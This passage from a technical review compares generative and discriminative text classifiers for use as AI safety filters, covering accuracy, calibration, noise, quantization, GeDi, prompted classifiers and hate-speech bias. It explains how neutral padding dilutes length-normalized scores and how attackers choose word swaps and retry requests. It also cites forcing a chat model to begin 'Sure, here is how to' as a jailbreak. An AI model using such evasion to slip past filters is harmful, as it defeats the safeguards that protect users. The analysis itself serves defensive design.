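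|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −5.1 | +7.2 | +30.7 | +34.0 |
| 20 | −5.8 | +17.7 | +38.5 | +41.8 |
| 100 | +6.2 | +16.0 | +15.7 | +17.5 |
| 1,000 | +6.0 | +8.0 | −0.9 | 0.0 |
| All | +0.2 | +0.3 | −2.0 | −2.4 |

On AG News, the standard generative classifier starts behind the discriminative one, takes the lead between 20 and 100 examples per class, and ends about level. On DBpedia, it starts far ahead and loses its lead by 1,000 examples per class. Adding a latent variable removes the early deficit on AG News, and Ding and Gimpel showed that the extra parameters do not explain the gain. Harmful texts also differ from one another in ways unrelated to harm, such as language and format, so a latent variable might help a safety filter too, though Ding and Gimpel did not test this.

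### Adding a class later

The generative LSTMs had a much larger advantage when Yogatama and colleagues introduced the classes one at a time and trained only on the newest. The discriminative LSTM learned to give every text the newest label, and its accuracy fell to 40.5 percent on AG News and 8.3 percent on DBpedia. The generative classifier with separate networks scored 90.7 and 94.8 percent, the same as when it was trained on all classes together, because adding a class only means training one more language model. An operator could add a new category of harm to such a filter without retraining the models for the existing categories. The experiment did not allow retraining on earlier classes, but an operator who has kept the old training data can retrain a discriminative filter on the old and new data together.

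Yogatama and colleagues also tried withholding every labelled example of one class and giving the models only a word vector for its name. The discriminative LSTM never predicted the missing class. The generative LSTM at first identified about 1 percent of the texts in that class, so they added the texts it had assigned to the class to its training data and retrained it. Recall then reached 54 to 83 percent on AG News, depending on the missing topic, but stayed below 18 percent for nine of the ten topics in a set of Yahoo questions. A filter given only the name of a new harm might therefore miss most examples of it.

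However, the generative LSTMs took about two days to train on the largest dataset, compared with about six hours for the discriminative one. They were slower mainly because a language model must compute a probability for every word in its vocabulary at each step.

### Five ways to train a transformer

Kasa and colleagues moved the comparison to transformers and varied the size of the model as well as the amount of data. They trained five kinds of classifier:

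- The encoder is the standard discriminative transformer.
- The masked language model receives the text followed by the words "The label is" and the label. In training, it learns to restore a hidden 15 percent of the tokens from the words on both sides. To classify a text, it predicts the hidden label.
- The label-first model is an autoregressive class-conditional language model, with the label in front of the text.
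- The label-last model is also autoregressive, but it predicts the label after reading the text.
- The discrete diffusion model also has the label at the end. Training hides a varying share of the tokens, up to all of them, and the model learns to reverse the process. To classify a text, it fills in the hidden label.

Only the label-first model estimates p(x|y) and applies Bayes' rule. Kasa and colleagues also call the diffusion model generative, but in an earlier workshop version of the paper they group it with the masked model as "pseudo-generative", since both learn to reconstruct tokens. Both classify by predicting the label from the text, as a discriminative classifier does. A win for either model is therefore evidence that learning to model text during training helps, but not that classifying with Bayes' rule does.

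The nine datasets have between 6,920 and 120,000 training texts. Six are about sentiment, one is about emotions and one is about news topics. The ninth consists of tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. Kasa and colleagues trained randomly initialized models with 1, 6 and 12 layers on 128, 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 examples and on the full data. They ran every combination for five types of classifier with three random seeds each, or 2,835 runs in total. The 12-layer models had between 110 and 160 million parameters, and enlarging the encoder and the masked model to match the diffusion model made no difference. The main measure was weighted F1, which averages the F1 of each class in proportion to the class's size.

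### The winner depends on the size of the model

With one layer, all five models performed close to random guessing when trained on little data. Only the encoder kept improving as the data grew, so it performed best and the two regimes did not appear. This is probably because a model this small has no spare capacity for predicting every word.

Among the six-layer models, the diffusion model did best on all nine datasets when there was little training data, ahead of the label-first model. The encoder overtook the diffusion model as the amount of data grew.

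With 12 layers, both the label-first and diffusion models beat the encoder on little data, but their lead shrank as the data grew. On the full data, the masked model came first on all nine datasets, ahead of the encoder, which is the standard choice for text classification. Kasa and colleagues attribute this to the masked model learning to restore words as well as classify text. They argue that restoring words acts like pretraining alongside the classification training and steers the model towards solutions that generalise better.

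When trained on little data, the label-last model was generally worse than the label-first model, and its results varied more between runs. On the full data, the label-last model did better, as Li and colleagues had also found. An operator with few examples who chose the label-last design to save compute would therefore lose accuracy.

The encoder may also have done poorly on little data because it had much less training. Kasa and colleagues trained the encoder for 30 passes over the data, the masked model for 200 and the autoregressive models for up to 100, while the diffusion model got 200,000 updates regardless of the dataset. With 128 examples and their smallest batch size of 32, 30 passes amount to only 120 updates. The encoder's learning rate was also at most a sixth of the diffusion model's. A network that starts with 110 million random weights may need more training than that to learn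 anything, whatever its objective. This explanation is weaker for the full datasets, which gave the encoder at least 6,000 updates at that batch size, although the masked model still had more than six times as many passes. A fairer test would train each model until its accuracy on held-out data stopped improving.

### The hate-speech tweets

The hate-speech dataset is the closest of the nine to a safety filter's task. As on every other dataset, the diffusion model did best on little data at six layers, and the masked model did best on full data at 12 layers. But weighted F1 is a poor measure of how well any of the models finds hate speech, because only 5.5 percent of the 2,000 test tweets are hate speech. Another 76.6 percent are offensive but not hateful, and 17.9 percent are neither.

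A classifier that labelled every tweet offensive would have a weighted F1 of 0.66. One that mislabelled all the hate speech as merely offensive but got every other tweet right would score 0.92. Neither would be useful to an operator who wanted to block hate speech but allow swearing. To choose between the five models, that operator would need each one's recall on hate speech at a fixed false-positive rate.

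Hate speech is also rare enough in the training data that 128 randomly chosen tweets would include only about seven examples of it. A score on this dataset with 128 training examples therefore mostly measures how well a model separates offensive tweets from inoffensive ones.

### Calibration

Kasa and colleagues discuss calibration mainly for a dataset of film-review sentences with five levels of sentiment. The encoder was well calibrated at every sample size, while the masked model matched it only with a lot of data. With little data, the label-first version of the 12-layer autoregressive model was better calibrated than the label-last version on seven of the nine datasets. The diffusion model gave all-or-nothing answers instead of probabilities, so they could not measure its calibration. They warn against relying on such a model where an application needs probabilities, especially on unbalanced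 data such as the hate-speech tweets.

A label-first model can become overconfident by adding up small errors. Film reviews in the IMDb dataset, another of the nine, average 314 tokens. If the model's log-likelihood ratio is off by 0.02 per token in favor of one class, the total for an average review is off by 6.3, which multiplies the odds by more than 500. Naive Bayes has the same problem when it counts related words twice. A language model should make smaller errors because it takes the preceding words into account, but they can still add up over a long prompt.

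The encoder's steady calibration may be only a limited advantage, because even a useless classifier can be well calibrated. The 12-layer encoder lagged when trained on little data, so its good calibration there may partly reflect low-confidence predictions. With more data it was both accurate and well calibrated, which makes it a better candidate for a filter whose operator sets the threshold according to how harmful each type of error is. Calibration stayed flat or got worse as the models grew from 1 layer to 12.

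The order of the labels also matters for filters that grade harm by severity. Such a filter should not give "harmless" and "severe" high probabilities but "mild" a very low one. With five sentiment levels, the predictions of the encoder and the masked model had no such double peak in more than 80 percent of cases.

### Random noise

Kasa and colleagues tested robustness by deleting a random share of the tokens in the test texts (token dropping) or replacing a random share with other tokens from the vocabulary (token substitution). They recorded how much noise it took to reduce a model's weighted F1 by 10 percent. The table gives the average over the nine datasets for models trained on the full data. Higher numbers mean more robust models.

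| Model | Dropping, 6 layers | Dropping, 12 layers | Substitution, 6 layers | Substitution, 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 47.8% | 51.1% | 37.8% | 32.2% |
| Masked | 46.7% | 34.4% | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| Label-first | 46.7% | 37.8% | 30.0% | 28.9% |
| Label-last | 51.1% | 46.7% | 21.1% | 22.2% |
| Diffusion | 53.3% | 54.4% | 34.4% | 35.6% |

The diffusion model was the most robust in three of the four columns, probably because it is trained to recover text from damaged versions. The encoder beat the label-first model in all four, but not always by a meaningful amount. Every figure is a multiple of 10/9, which suggests that Kasa and colleagues raised the noise in steps of ten percentage points. If so, the encoder's 1.1-point lead in the first column equals one step on one of the nine datasets. Its 13.3-point lead with 12 layers is more convincing.

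Substituting random words hurt every model more than deleting words did. A text often still makes sense with a word missing, but a random word rarely fits its surroundings. The label-last model was affected most, and its limit at 12 layers fell from 46.7 to 22.2 percent. Kasa and colleagues explain that it has to predict the label from a context full of wrong words. The label-first model scores the same wrong words under every label, so a word that is equally improbable under all of them has little effect on the comparison.

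Random noise doesn't simulate an attack well because an attacker chooses which words to change. In the earlier invented text, four tokens contribute 0.1, 2.4, −0.3 and 3.8 to a log-likelihood ratio of 6. If the other contributions stay the same, deleting one token at random lowers the total by 1.5 on average, while replacing the token that contributes most with a neutral synonym lowers it by 3.8. The attacker also needs the chat model to understand the request, so they can't replace a third of the words with gibberish. And attackers can try many versions of a request until one gets through, so the best change they can find matters more to them than the average effect of a change.

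A change of domain also differs from random noise. A filter trained on tweets may have to judge long chat prompts, which are fluent but have different topics, vocabulary and formats, and words that indicated harm in tweets may be innocent there. Random noise damages texts of all classes in the same way and doesn't change what the surviving words mean. Kasa and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold when the distribution of texts changes. The noise tests are more informative about accidental damage, such as text that a scanner has misread.

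### Running the classifier at lower precision

Since a generative classifier needs a pass for every class, an operator may want to reduce the computation in each pass. One way is quantization, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits. Rahaman, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Quantization of Generative and Discriminative LSTM Text Classifiers*, tested how well each kind of classifier tolerates it. At the usual 32 bits, their generative LSTM had an accuracy of 88.95 percent on AG News and 95.93 percent on DBpedia, and their discriminative LSTM had 89.51 and 97.62 percent. They then reduced both to between 8 and 3 bits without retraining.

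This kind of quantization requires a sample of texts to determine the range of values each layer must represent. (Engineers call this step calibration, but it is unrelated to the accuracy of probabilities.) With a random sample of training texts, the discriminative LSTM stayed largely stable until 3 bits, while the generative one declined noticeably below 6 bits and rapidly from 5. With a sample containing equal numbers from each class, the generative LSTM remained stable down to 4 bits and lost less than 4 percent at 3 bits, compared with more than 7 percent with the random sample.

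Rahaman and colleagues attribute the difference to class imbalance in the random sample. That explanation seems unlikely for AG News, whose four topics each make up exactly a quarter of the training data. They sampled a quarter of the training texts, more than 20,000 articles, and a random sample of that size would contain nearly equal numbers from each topic. The two samples may have differed in some other way.

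A second experiment gives clearer evidence because it deliberately left whole classes out of the sample. The fewer classes the sample contained, the worse the generative LSTM performed at low precision, while the discriminative LSTM declined more gradually. The operator of a safety filter might well use a sample of recent traffic, which could be 99.9 percent harmless and so contain practically one class. Adding known harmful texts to the sample would be an easy precaution.

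Generative classifiers are probably sensitive because their classifications depend on a small difference between two much larger numbers. For example, a text of 50 tokens might have a log-probability of −244 under one class and −250 under the other, a difference of 6. Rounding errors that are small relative to 250 can still be large relative to 6, unless they affect both classes equally.

Rahaman and colleagues also replaced random characters in the test texts, up to one in ten. At full precision, the generative LSTM lost accuracy more slowly than the discriminative one, especially once more than 2 percent of characters were wrong. Kasa and colleagues found the opposite for the label-first transformer and the encoder. The kind of noise might explain the conflict, because a misspelt word usually matches nothing in the vocabulary, whereas a randomly substituted token can be a real word that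 points to the wrong class. The amount of noise probably does not explain it, since changing one character in ten alters about 41 percent of five-letter words, well within the range of the transformer tests. The networks also differed, so neither result supports a general rule about which approach tolerates noise better.

Quantization removed the generative LSTM's advantage on noisy text. At 3 and 4 bits, the generative LSTM's accuracy dropped sharply once about 4 percent of characters were wrong, while the discriminative LSTM lost less accuracy. Training the generative LSTM on noisy text reduced this drop.

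### Why pretrained filters may behave differently

Kasa and colleagues trained every model from scratch to isolate the effect of the training objective. Developers of safety filters rarely train from scratch. Guard models, for example, start from language models already trained on large amounts of text.

This difference matters most when labelled examples are few, which is when the generative approach looked best. A model that starts from random weights has to learn English and the task from the same examples. In one of the sentiment datasets, 128 sentences contain about 3,200 tokens. The label-first model learns from predicting all of these tokens, while the encoder learns from only 128 labels. Part of the label-first model's advantage may come from learning more about the language, which a pretrained encoder already knows. Ding and Gimpel saw a small version of this effect when they gave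 their LSTMs pretrained word vectors, which improved the discriminative classifiers more than the generative ones.

Pretraining could also help the generative side. A pretrained language model estimates the probability of ordinary text well, so a label-first model built on it would mainly have to learn how harmful and harmless texts differ. The experiments with models trained from scratch cannot show which effect is larger, and Kasa and colleagues leave the question to future work. Much the same team later included pretrained models in *Generative vs Discriminative?* (Kasa, Raavi and colleagues, 2026), but to study shortcuts, where the label-first models did worse than the encoders.

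## GeDi and other language models conditioned on the class

In *GeDi*, Krause and colleagues (2020) built a class-conditional language model for toxicity by fine-tuning a 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They used Jigsaw's collection of Wikipedia discussion comments, which human raters had labelled toxic or non-toxic, and began each comment with a code for its label. This matches the label-first design, except that the model had already been trained on English text without labels.

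Krause and colleagues used GeDi to steer a larger model away from toxic text rather than to block the text afterwards. Steering requires a probability of toxicity for every token the larger model might write next, so GeDi contains a toxicity classifier. The changes that made the classifier's probabilities usable would also matter for a safety filter.

### Two passes for every possible next token

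Suppose the larger model has written the tokens x₁ to xₜ₋₁ and is about to choose xₜ. GeDi processes the text so far twice, once with the toxic code in front and once with the non-toxic code. Each pass gives a probability for every possible next token. For each candidate, GeDi multiplies this probability by the probability of the earlier tokens under the same code to get the probability of the text including the candidate. It then applies Bayes' rule with equal priors to the two results to get the probability that the text is non-toxic.

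GeDi raises this probability to a power ω, multiplies it by the larger model's own probability for the candidate, and rescales the results to sum to one. A higher ω steers more strongly.

In an invented example, the text so far is the single token "Total", which has a probability of 0.001 under the non-toxic code and 0.002 under the toxic one. The larger model has two candidates for the second token.

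| Candidate | Probability after the non-toxic code | Probability after the toxic code | p(non-toxic) for both tokens together | Larger model's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| respect | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| idiot | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.03 |

For "respect", the two products are 0.001 × 0.006 and 0.002 × 0.001, or three to one in favour of non-toxic. For "idiot", they are 40 to one in favour of toxic. If these were the only candidates, the larger model alone would write "idiot" 75 percent of the time. Steering reduces this to 9 percent with ω = 1 and 0.3 percent with ω = 2.

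GeDi can score all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary as candidates for the next token in two passes. A discriminative classifier that reads from left to right would have to process each candidate separately, because it can judge a token only after reading it. Krause and colleagues generated text more than 30 times faster with GeDi than with an earlier method that steers using a discriminative classifier's gradients. A filter that only judges existing text doesn't benefit from this, because a discriminative classifier then needs one pass and GeDi still needs two. Kwak, Kim and Hwang (2022), in *Language Detoxification with Attribute-Discriminative Latent Space*, also criticise GeDi for using extra memory, since it keeps a second language model loaded alongside the one that writes.

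### Dividing the evidence by the length of the text

Bayes' rule in its plain form worked badly on longer texts. The log-likelihood ratio adds up over tokens, so late in a text it was often so large that nearly every candidate got a probability close to 0 or 1. Krause and colleagues therefore divided the log-likelihood by the number of tokens, T, and multiplied it by a scale α that the model learns in training. With equal priors, the score becomes

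log-odds of toxicity = (α/T) × [log p(x|toxic) − log p(x|non-toxic)]

This division, called length normalization, keeps small errors from accumulating over a long text. An error of 0.02 per token stays at 0.02 at any length, so with α = 10 it shifts the log-odds by only 0.2.

If the priors are equal and the threshold is 0.5, the division and the scale make the classifier less confident but don't change any of its classifications, because they don't change the sign of the score. At any other threshold, the division affects which texts the filter flags, because it lowers the scores of long texts more than those of short ones.

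Length normalization is a weakness in a filter because neutral padding lowers the score of a harmful request. Suppose a harmful request of 20 tokens has a log-likelihood ratio of 12. With α = 10, its log-odds are 10 × 12 / 20 = 6, a probability of 0.998. If the user adds 380 tokens of neutral text, the ratio is still 12, but the log-odds fall to 0.3 and the probability to 0.57. Without length normalization, the padding would not affect the score. An operator could avoid the problem by scoring short stretches separately and using the highest score, although more stretches mean more chances of a false alarm.

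### A loss that mixes the two kinds of training

The third change was to the training loss. Ordinary training of a class-conditional language model minimises a generative loss, the average of −log p(xₜ|x₁…xₜ₋₁, y) over the tokens of each text, where y is the text's true label. Krause and colleagues added a discriminative loss, −log p(y|x), in which p(y|x) is the probability that GeDi calculates with Bayes' rule. The total is

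λ × generative loss + (1 − λ) × discriminative loss

With λ = 1, this is purely generative training. Their mixed version used λ = 0.6.

The generative and discriminative parts of the loss reward different things. Suppose a toxic comment has a log-probability of −150 under the toxic code and −151 under the non-toxic one. If the model gets better at predicting ordinary words, both numbers might rise by 10. The generative loss improves, but the difference is still 1, so the comment is no easier to classify. The discriminative loss depends only on that difference. It pushes the comment's probability up under the right code and down under the wrong one, most strongly for comments that the model currently misclassifies. Only the discriminative loss trains the scale α, because α does not appear in the generative loss.

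Krause and colleagues compared pure and mixed training on film reviews and on two tasks about pairs of sentences, such as deciding whether a sentence answers a question. Mixed training gave higher classification accuracy but also higher perplexity, meaning the model predicted the text less well. They did not run this comparison on toxic comments.

Both versions have the same network and apply the same Bayes' rule, so the gain in accuracy must come from the training objective. According to Liang and Jordan's analysis, discriminative training should help when the model of the data is wrong and labels are plentiful. The result therefore suggests that even a pretrained transformer models p(x|y) inaccurately enough for discriminative training to help. Because GeDi classifies text generatively but is trained with a partly discriminative objective, its successes are not evidence for purely generative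 training.

Krause and colleagues tested GeDi on toxicity by using it to guide a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, starting from prompts likely to lead to aggressive text. Human raters scored the results from 1 to 3 for toxicity and from 1 to 4 for linguistic quality. Text steered by GeDi was significantly less toxic with both the pure and the mixed loss, and the mixed loss had the highest quality score of any method, 3.44. The mixed loss's higher perplexity did no visible harm, probably because the larger model generates the text and GeDi only ranks the options. But these ratings don't measure how often GeDi would flag a harmless comment, which an operator would need to know before using it as a filter.

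### Earlier hybrids

Researchers had combined generative and discriminative training long before GeDi. *Classification with Hybrid Generative/Discriminative Models* (Raina et al., 2003) divided newsgroup messages into parts, such as the subject line and the body. It estimated word frequencies by counting, as naive Bayes does, and then trained one weight per part discriminatively. One version also divided each part's log-likelihood by its length. The hybrid could make fewer errors than either naive Bayes or logistic regression. GeDi's α has the same role as these weights. Training a few weights takes few labelled examples, so an operator with little data could keep the generative model fixed and fit only α.

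GeDi's loss goes further by training every parameter of the network on the generative and discriminative objectives at once. In *Principled Hybrids of Generative and Discriminative Models*, Lasserre, Bishop and Minka (2006) objected that earlier blends of this kind were heuristics that did not correspond to any single probabilistic model. They proposed a model with two sets of parameters, one for p(y|x) and one for p(x), and a prior that controls how far the two sets may differ. Forcing the sets to be equal gives generative training, and letting them vary independently gives discriminative training. In their experiments on recognising objects in images with few labels, a setting in between gave the best results. They objected to how earlier blends were justified, but their finding that a blend worked best agrees with GeDi's.

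Kwak and colleagues also combine a language-model loss with a discriminative one, but they train a small block on top of the original, frozen GPT-2, so they don't need a second language model. Their discriminative loss comes from a separate classifier that takes the block's hidden states as input. GeDi has no such classifier, so its discriminative loss directly improves the likelihoods it uses to classify text.

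### Replacing the codes with prompts

A pretrained language model can also act as a generative classifier without fine-tuning if a description of the class replaces the control code. *Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction* (2022) applies GeDi's ratio in this way. It steers the model by comparing the probability of a continuation after a positive context with its probability after a negative one, and the effect is stronger on smaller models.

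In *Toxicity Detection with Generative Prompt-based Inference*, Wang and Chang (2022) conditioned a language model on the class to detect toxicity. They measured the probability GPT-2 Large assigned to a social media post after the instruction "Write a text that contains" some kind of toxic content, and after the same instruction with "doesn't contain". The discriminative alternative showed the model the post, asked whether it was toxic, and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

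Neither the discriminative nor the generative method worked well. Averaged over three datasets, their macro-F1 scores (the plain average of the F1 scores for the toxic and non-toxic classes) were 0.53 and 0.52, compared with 0.50 for random guessing. Adding a few unlabelled posts to the generative prompt as examples raised its score to 0.58, but Wang and Chang did not report the same addition for the discriminative method. On one dataset, a plain list of bad words scored 0.65, higher than every version of either method, which they attribute to the fact that the dataset's creators collected it by keyword.

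Small changes in wording also had large effects. On a dataset consisting mainly of ethnic slurs, the generative method scored 0.54 with a prompt that mentioned slurs and insults to black people, but 0.39 with one that mentioned "offensive or toxic content". The discriminative method ranged from 0.35 to 0.55 on another dataset. Wang and Chang used the best prompt they found for each dataset, so even the modest averages are optimistic for an operator without labels for choosing prompts. The negative prompts may be part of the problem, because GPT-2 was not trained to follow instructions, and an instruction to avoid slurs still mentions slurs, which could make them more probable.

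### Noisy channel prompting

*Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification* (Min, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) tested prompted classifiers more systematically, on 11 datasets of reviews, news and questions. "Noisy channel" is a term from communication theory for working backwards from a received message to its source. To classify a film review, the paper's generative method compares the review's probability after "It was great" with its probability after "It was terrible". The discriminative method compares the probabilities of the two phrases after the review. A corrected version of the discriminative method divides each phrase's probability by its probability after an empty input, so that the method does not choose a phrase just because it is common.

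They used GPT-2 Large with at most 16 labelled examples in total, drawn at random without balancing the classes. They tested each dataset with four wordings of the labels and, when there were examples, five random samples of them. The table gives the average accuracy, then the accuracy with the worst combination of wording and sample, both as percentages averaged over the datasets.

| How the model uses the examples | Discriminative | Corrected discriminative | Generative |
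|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 43.5 / 34.9 | 50.5 / 43.6 | 52.0 / 47.0 |
| All 16 in one prompt | 38.5 / 29.1 | 48.8 / 36.9 | 58.9 / 50.8 |
| One per prompt, results multiplied | 41.4 / 31.4 | 55.8 / 43.6 | 57.3 / 49.8 |
| Trains the vectors of a prompt | 48.4 / 29.5 | – | 61.7 / 53.0 |
| Trains the output layer | 57.7 / 47.1 | – | – |

The generative method did better in every row where Min and colleagues tested both, and its lead was larger in the worst case than on average. With only examples in the prompt, the best generative version beat the best discriminative one by 3.1 points on average and 7.2 points in the worst case. However, the corrected discriminative method had the highest best-case accuracy on most datasets. An operator with enough labelled data to find a good prompt might therefore prefer the corrected discriminative method, but the generative method is safer for an operator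 who has to guess at the wording.

These results partly answer whether the generative advantage on small datasets survives pretraining, a question Kasa and colleagues left open. The advantage survived with 16 examples, but on the four datasets where Min and colleagues varied the number of examples, training the output layer had overtaken the generative method by 64. With full training sets, training a discriminative prompt also beat it. The trained methods changed only a tiny share of the network's parameters, so a fully fine-tuned generative model might have kept its lead with more examples.

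The generative method was also much less sensitive to an imbalance between the labels. Min and colleagues tested this by removing every training example with one of the two labels. On two sets of film reviews, every trained discriminative method, including one that fine-tuned the whole network, fell to about 50 percent accuracy because it never predicted the missing label. A trained generative prompt still reached 85.5 and 80.9 percent. The model learned from the remaining examples what film reviews look like, and it had already learned in pretraining what tends to follow "It was terrible".

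This property is useful for a filter because its operator may have plenty of harmless traffic but no examples of a new harm. But it depends on how well the pretrained model has learned the meaning of the missing class's name. GPT-2 had clearly learned the meaning of "terrible" much better than that of Wang and Chang's descriptions of toxicity.

The generative method also did clearly worse than training the output layer on two datasets. The task in the first is to identify what type of answer a question requires, and in the second to decide whether a sentence is subjective. The generative prompt scored 37.1 percent on the first and 75.5 percent on the second, while training the output layer scored 54.1 and 86.3 percent. Min and colleagues suggest that such tasks are too unlike language modelling. Deciding whether a prompt is a request for harmful help may be more like these tasks than like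 judging a review, since a harmful and a harmless question can share a topic and most of their words.

### Gen-Z and hate speech

Kumar, Park and Tsvetkov (2023), in *Gen-Z*, developed the generative prompt further and included hate speech in their tests. They made two changes. The first was to describe the source and subject of the text along with the label, as in "This Reddit post contains hate speech about race". The second was to use several paraphrases of each description, written by ChatGPT and checked by hand, and add up the text's probabilities over them:

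p(x|y) ∝ Σ_z p(x|z)

where z runs over the paraphrases for label y. This makes the verdict depend less on any one wording, but it multiplies the cost. With ten paraphrases and two labels, the filter has to run every text through the model 20 times. Kumar and colleagues found that the gains levelled off at between six and ten paraphrases.

The table gives their macro-F1 on five hate-speech tests, using GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, and no labelled examples. The first test uses posts from a white supremacist forum, and the others are parts of Ethos, a collection of online comments. The discriminative methods include the correction for common phrases. The figure after ± is the standard deviation over ten runs with different paraphrases.

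| Test | Discriminative, one description | Generative, one description | Discriminative, several | Generative, several (Gen-Z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum posts | 38.7 ± 0.9 | 55.8 ± 0.9 | 29.9 ± 0.3 | 62.6 ± 0.3 |
| National origin | 54.9 ± 2.1 | 50.4 ± 3.0 | 55.7 ± 1.5 | 56.3 ± 0.8 |
| Sexual orientation | 52.5 ± 5.4 | 52.7 ± 2.8 | 55.3 ± 1.7 | 62.3 ± 1.6 |
| Race | 54.5 ± 4.3 | 56.1 ± 3.1 | 50.9 ± 1.9 | 60.5 ± 1.3 |
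| Religion | 62.3 ± 2.8 | 62.9 ± 3.7 | 62.8 ± 1.3 | 70.1 ± 0.9 |

Gen-Z has the best score in every row, but with a single description, the generative method was clearly ahead only on the forum posts. On the four Ethos tests, it trailed once and led by less than two points three times. Most of Gen-Z's lead on Ethos comes from combining paraphrases, which helped the generative method every time but the discriminative one only sometimes.

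Gen-Z's stability also comes mostly from the paraphrases. With one description, the standard deviation averages 3.1 points for the discriminative method and 2.7 for the generative one. With several descriptions, these averages fall to 1.3 and 1.0. So the generative form by itself did little to reduce sensitivity to wording on these tests, in contrast to Min and colleagues' results on other kinds of text.

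A low standard deviation can also be a bad sign. Without the correction, the discriminative method with several descriptions scored 10.1 on the forum posts with no variation. A classifier that called every post hateful would get this score if 11 percent of the posts were hateful. But the same uncorrected method had the best score on national origin, 63.2.

Kumar and colleagues also compared Gen-Z with prompts that contained 8 or 16 labelled examples. On the race test, the standard discriminative prompt scored 36.4 with a standard deviation of 11.8, well below Gen-Z with no examples. On one set of film reviews, the same kind of prompt scored 93.1 against Gen-Z's 87.0. Labelled examples helped with sentiment but not with hate speech, perhaps because a few examples cannot cover the many forms of hate speech.

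None of these hate-speech scores is good enough for a working filter. Newer models have learned far more about harmful text than GPT-J, but Kumar and colleagues deliberately left out instruction-tuned models, the kind behind today's chatbots. They argue that instruction tuning turns a model into a discriminative classifier and makes it unsuitable for scoring text this way. If they are right, a developer would have to build a generative filter on a base model, trained only on raw text.

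### No direct comparison with a guard model

The most useful experiment for choosing between the two approaches would be to fine-tune two copies of one large pretrained model on the same labelled prompts. One copy would learn to predict the prompt after its label, and the other to write a verdict after the prompt, as a guard model does. The experiment would then compare their recall at the same false-positive rate. No such comparison for harmful prompts or jailbreaks seems to have appeared by late 2026. The test of Prefix Probing by Yang and colleagues doesn't qualify because that method never estimates p(x|y).

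The closest published experiment is by Li, Karan and Chen (2025) in *Blink of an eye*, a mainly theoretical paper about why a model's behaviour can change within a few tokens. They treat a language model as a mixture of sub-populations, such as safe and unsafe text. As in GeDi, each new token is evidence about which sub-population the text belongs to. In one example, the sub-populations are two coins with slightly different chances of heads. The number of tosses needed to tell the coins apart grows with the inverse square of the difference between those chances, regardless of the length of the full sequence.

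Li, Karan and Chen forced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to begin its answers with part of the phrase "Sure, here is how to". Only a few tokens of the phrase were enough to make the share of harmful answers jump. When the evidence is concentrated in so few tokens, length normalization would hide much of it by averaging it over a long text.

They then built a jailbreak detector from the ratio between a text's likelihood under an unaligned version of Llama-3.1-8B and its likelihood under the aligned version. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the detector caught between 0 and 10 percent of jailbreaks. They compared it with a perplexity threshold and a small classifier that reads the model's activations, but not with a guard model.

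This poor result is only weak evidence of how a properly trained generative filter would perform, because neither model had learned p(x|y) from labelled jailbreaks and harmless prompts. Safety training mainly changes how a model answers, so the two versions may assign similar probabilities to the wording of a jailbreak even when they would respond to it differently. GeDi, by contrast, learned its two codes from labelled examples of the classes it had to separate.

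## Toxic comments and identity terms: the CivilComments test

Some words are common in toxic comments without making a comment toxic. The best-known examples are the names of identity groups, which appear in both attacks and peaceful discussion online. A filter that treats such a name as a sign of toxicity can be accurate on average and still flag many harmless comments about the group. Researchers test for this shortcut with CivilComments, a collection of comments on online articles. Li and colleagues found that a generative classifier performed better on its worst group in CivilComments than discriminative classifiers did on theirs, but Kasa and colleagues later found the opposite.

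### The dataset and its shortcut

Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, released 1.8 million comments that crowd workers had rated for toxicity, defined as rude or disrespectful content that might make someone leave a discussion. The workers also marked the identity groups mentioned in 450,000 of the comments. Eight percent of all the comments were toxic, compared with 21 percent of those that mention transgender people and 28 percent of those that mention homosexual people. The odds of toxicity are therefore about 4.6 times as high for comments that mention homosexual people as for all comments, a difference of 1.5 in log-odds.

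Identity terms are associated with toxicity in the training data, so a generative classifier using Bayes' rule would count them as evidence of toxicity even if it modeled p(x|y) perfectly. It can avoid this shortcut only if the rest of the comment provides enough evidence to outweigh the identity term.

Borkan and colleagues tested two versions of the classifier behind Perspective, a public service for scoring toxicity. Using simple artificial sentences, they measured how often a harmless sentence with a given identity term scored lower than a toxic sentence without it. For "homosexual", the first version got this right 43 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. A later version, whose developers had added harmless training examples containing such terms, got it right 91 percent of the time. On real comments, the improvement was mostly limited to short ones.

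*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) turned the 450,000 comments into the benchmark that later studies use. It splits the comments mentioning each of eight identities into toxic and harmless, giving 16 overlapping groups for measuring worst-group accuracy. Errors are missed toxic comments in the toxic groups and false alarms in the harmless ones.

The table shows both kinds of error for DistilBERT, a pretrained encoder fine-tuned to do about equally well on toxic and harmless comments. The shares of toxic comments come from the paper's counts for the test data.

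| Identity mentioned | Share of comments that are toxic | Harmless comments flagged | Toxic comments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 31.5% | 27.8% | 20.4% |
| White | 28.2% | 26.6% | 21.2% |
| LGBTQ | 27.5% | 24.0% | 26.3% |
| Muslim | 23.3% | 19.3% | 27.9% |
| Male | 15.4% | 11.6% | 24.9% |
| Other religions | 14.9% | 12.6% | 28.0% |
| Female | 13.8% | 10.0% | 26.3% |
| Christian | 9.4% | 7.4% | 30.8% |

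The false alarm rate for each group closely follows the share of comments mentioning that group that are toxic. The encoder flagged harmless comments that mention Black people almost four times as often as those that mention Christians, and it missed toxic comments about Christians most often. Some of this may have other causes, since Koh and colleagues point out that raters may disagree more about comments on some groups than on others.

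Worst-group accuracy on CivilComments also depends on the balance between toxic and harmless comments. Toxic comments are a small minority, so an ordinary classifier misses many of them whatever group they mention. With standard training, DistilBERT had an average accuracy of 92.2 percent and a worst-group accuracy of 56.0 percent, and it was right on only 57.4 percent of toxic comments that mention other religions. Showing it toxic and harmless comments equally often during training, without using the identity labels, raised worst-group accuracy to 69.2 percent and lowered average accuracy to 89.8 percent.

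### Why a discriminative classifier stops learning

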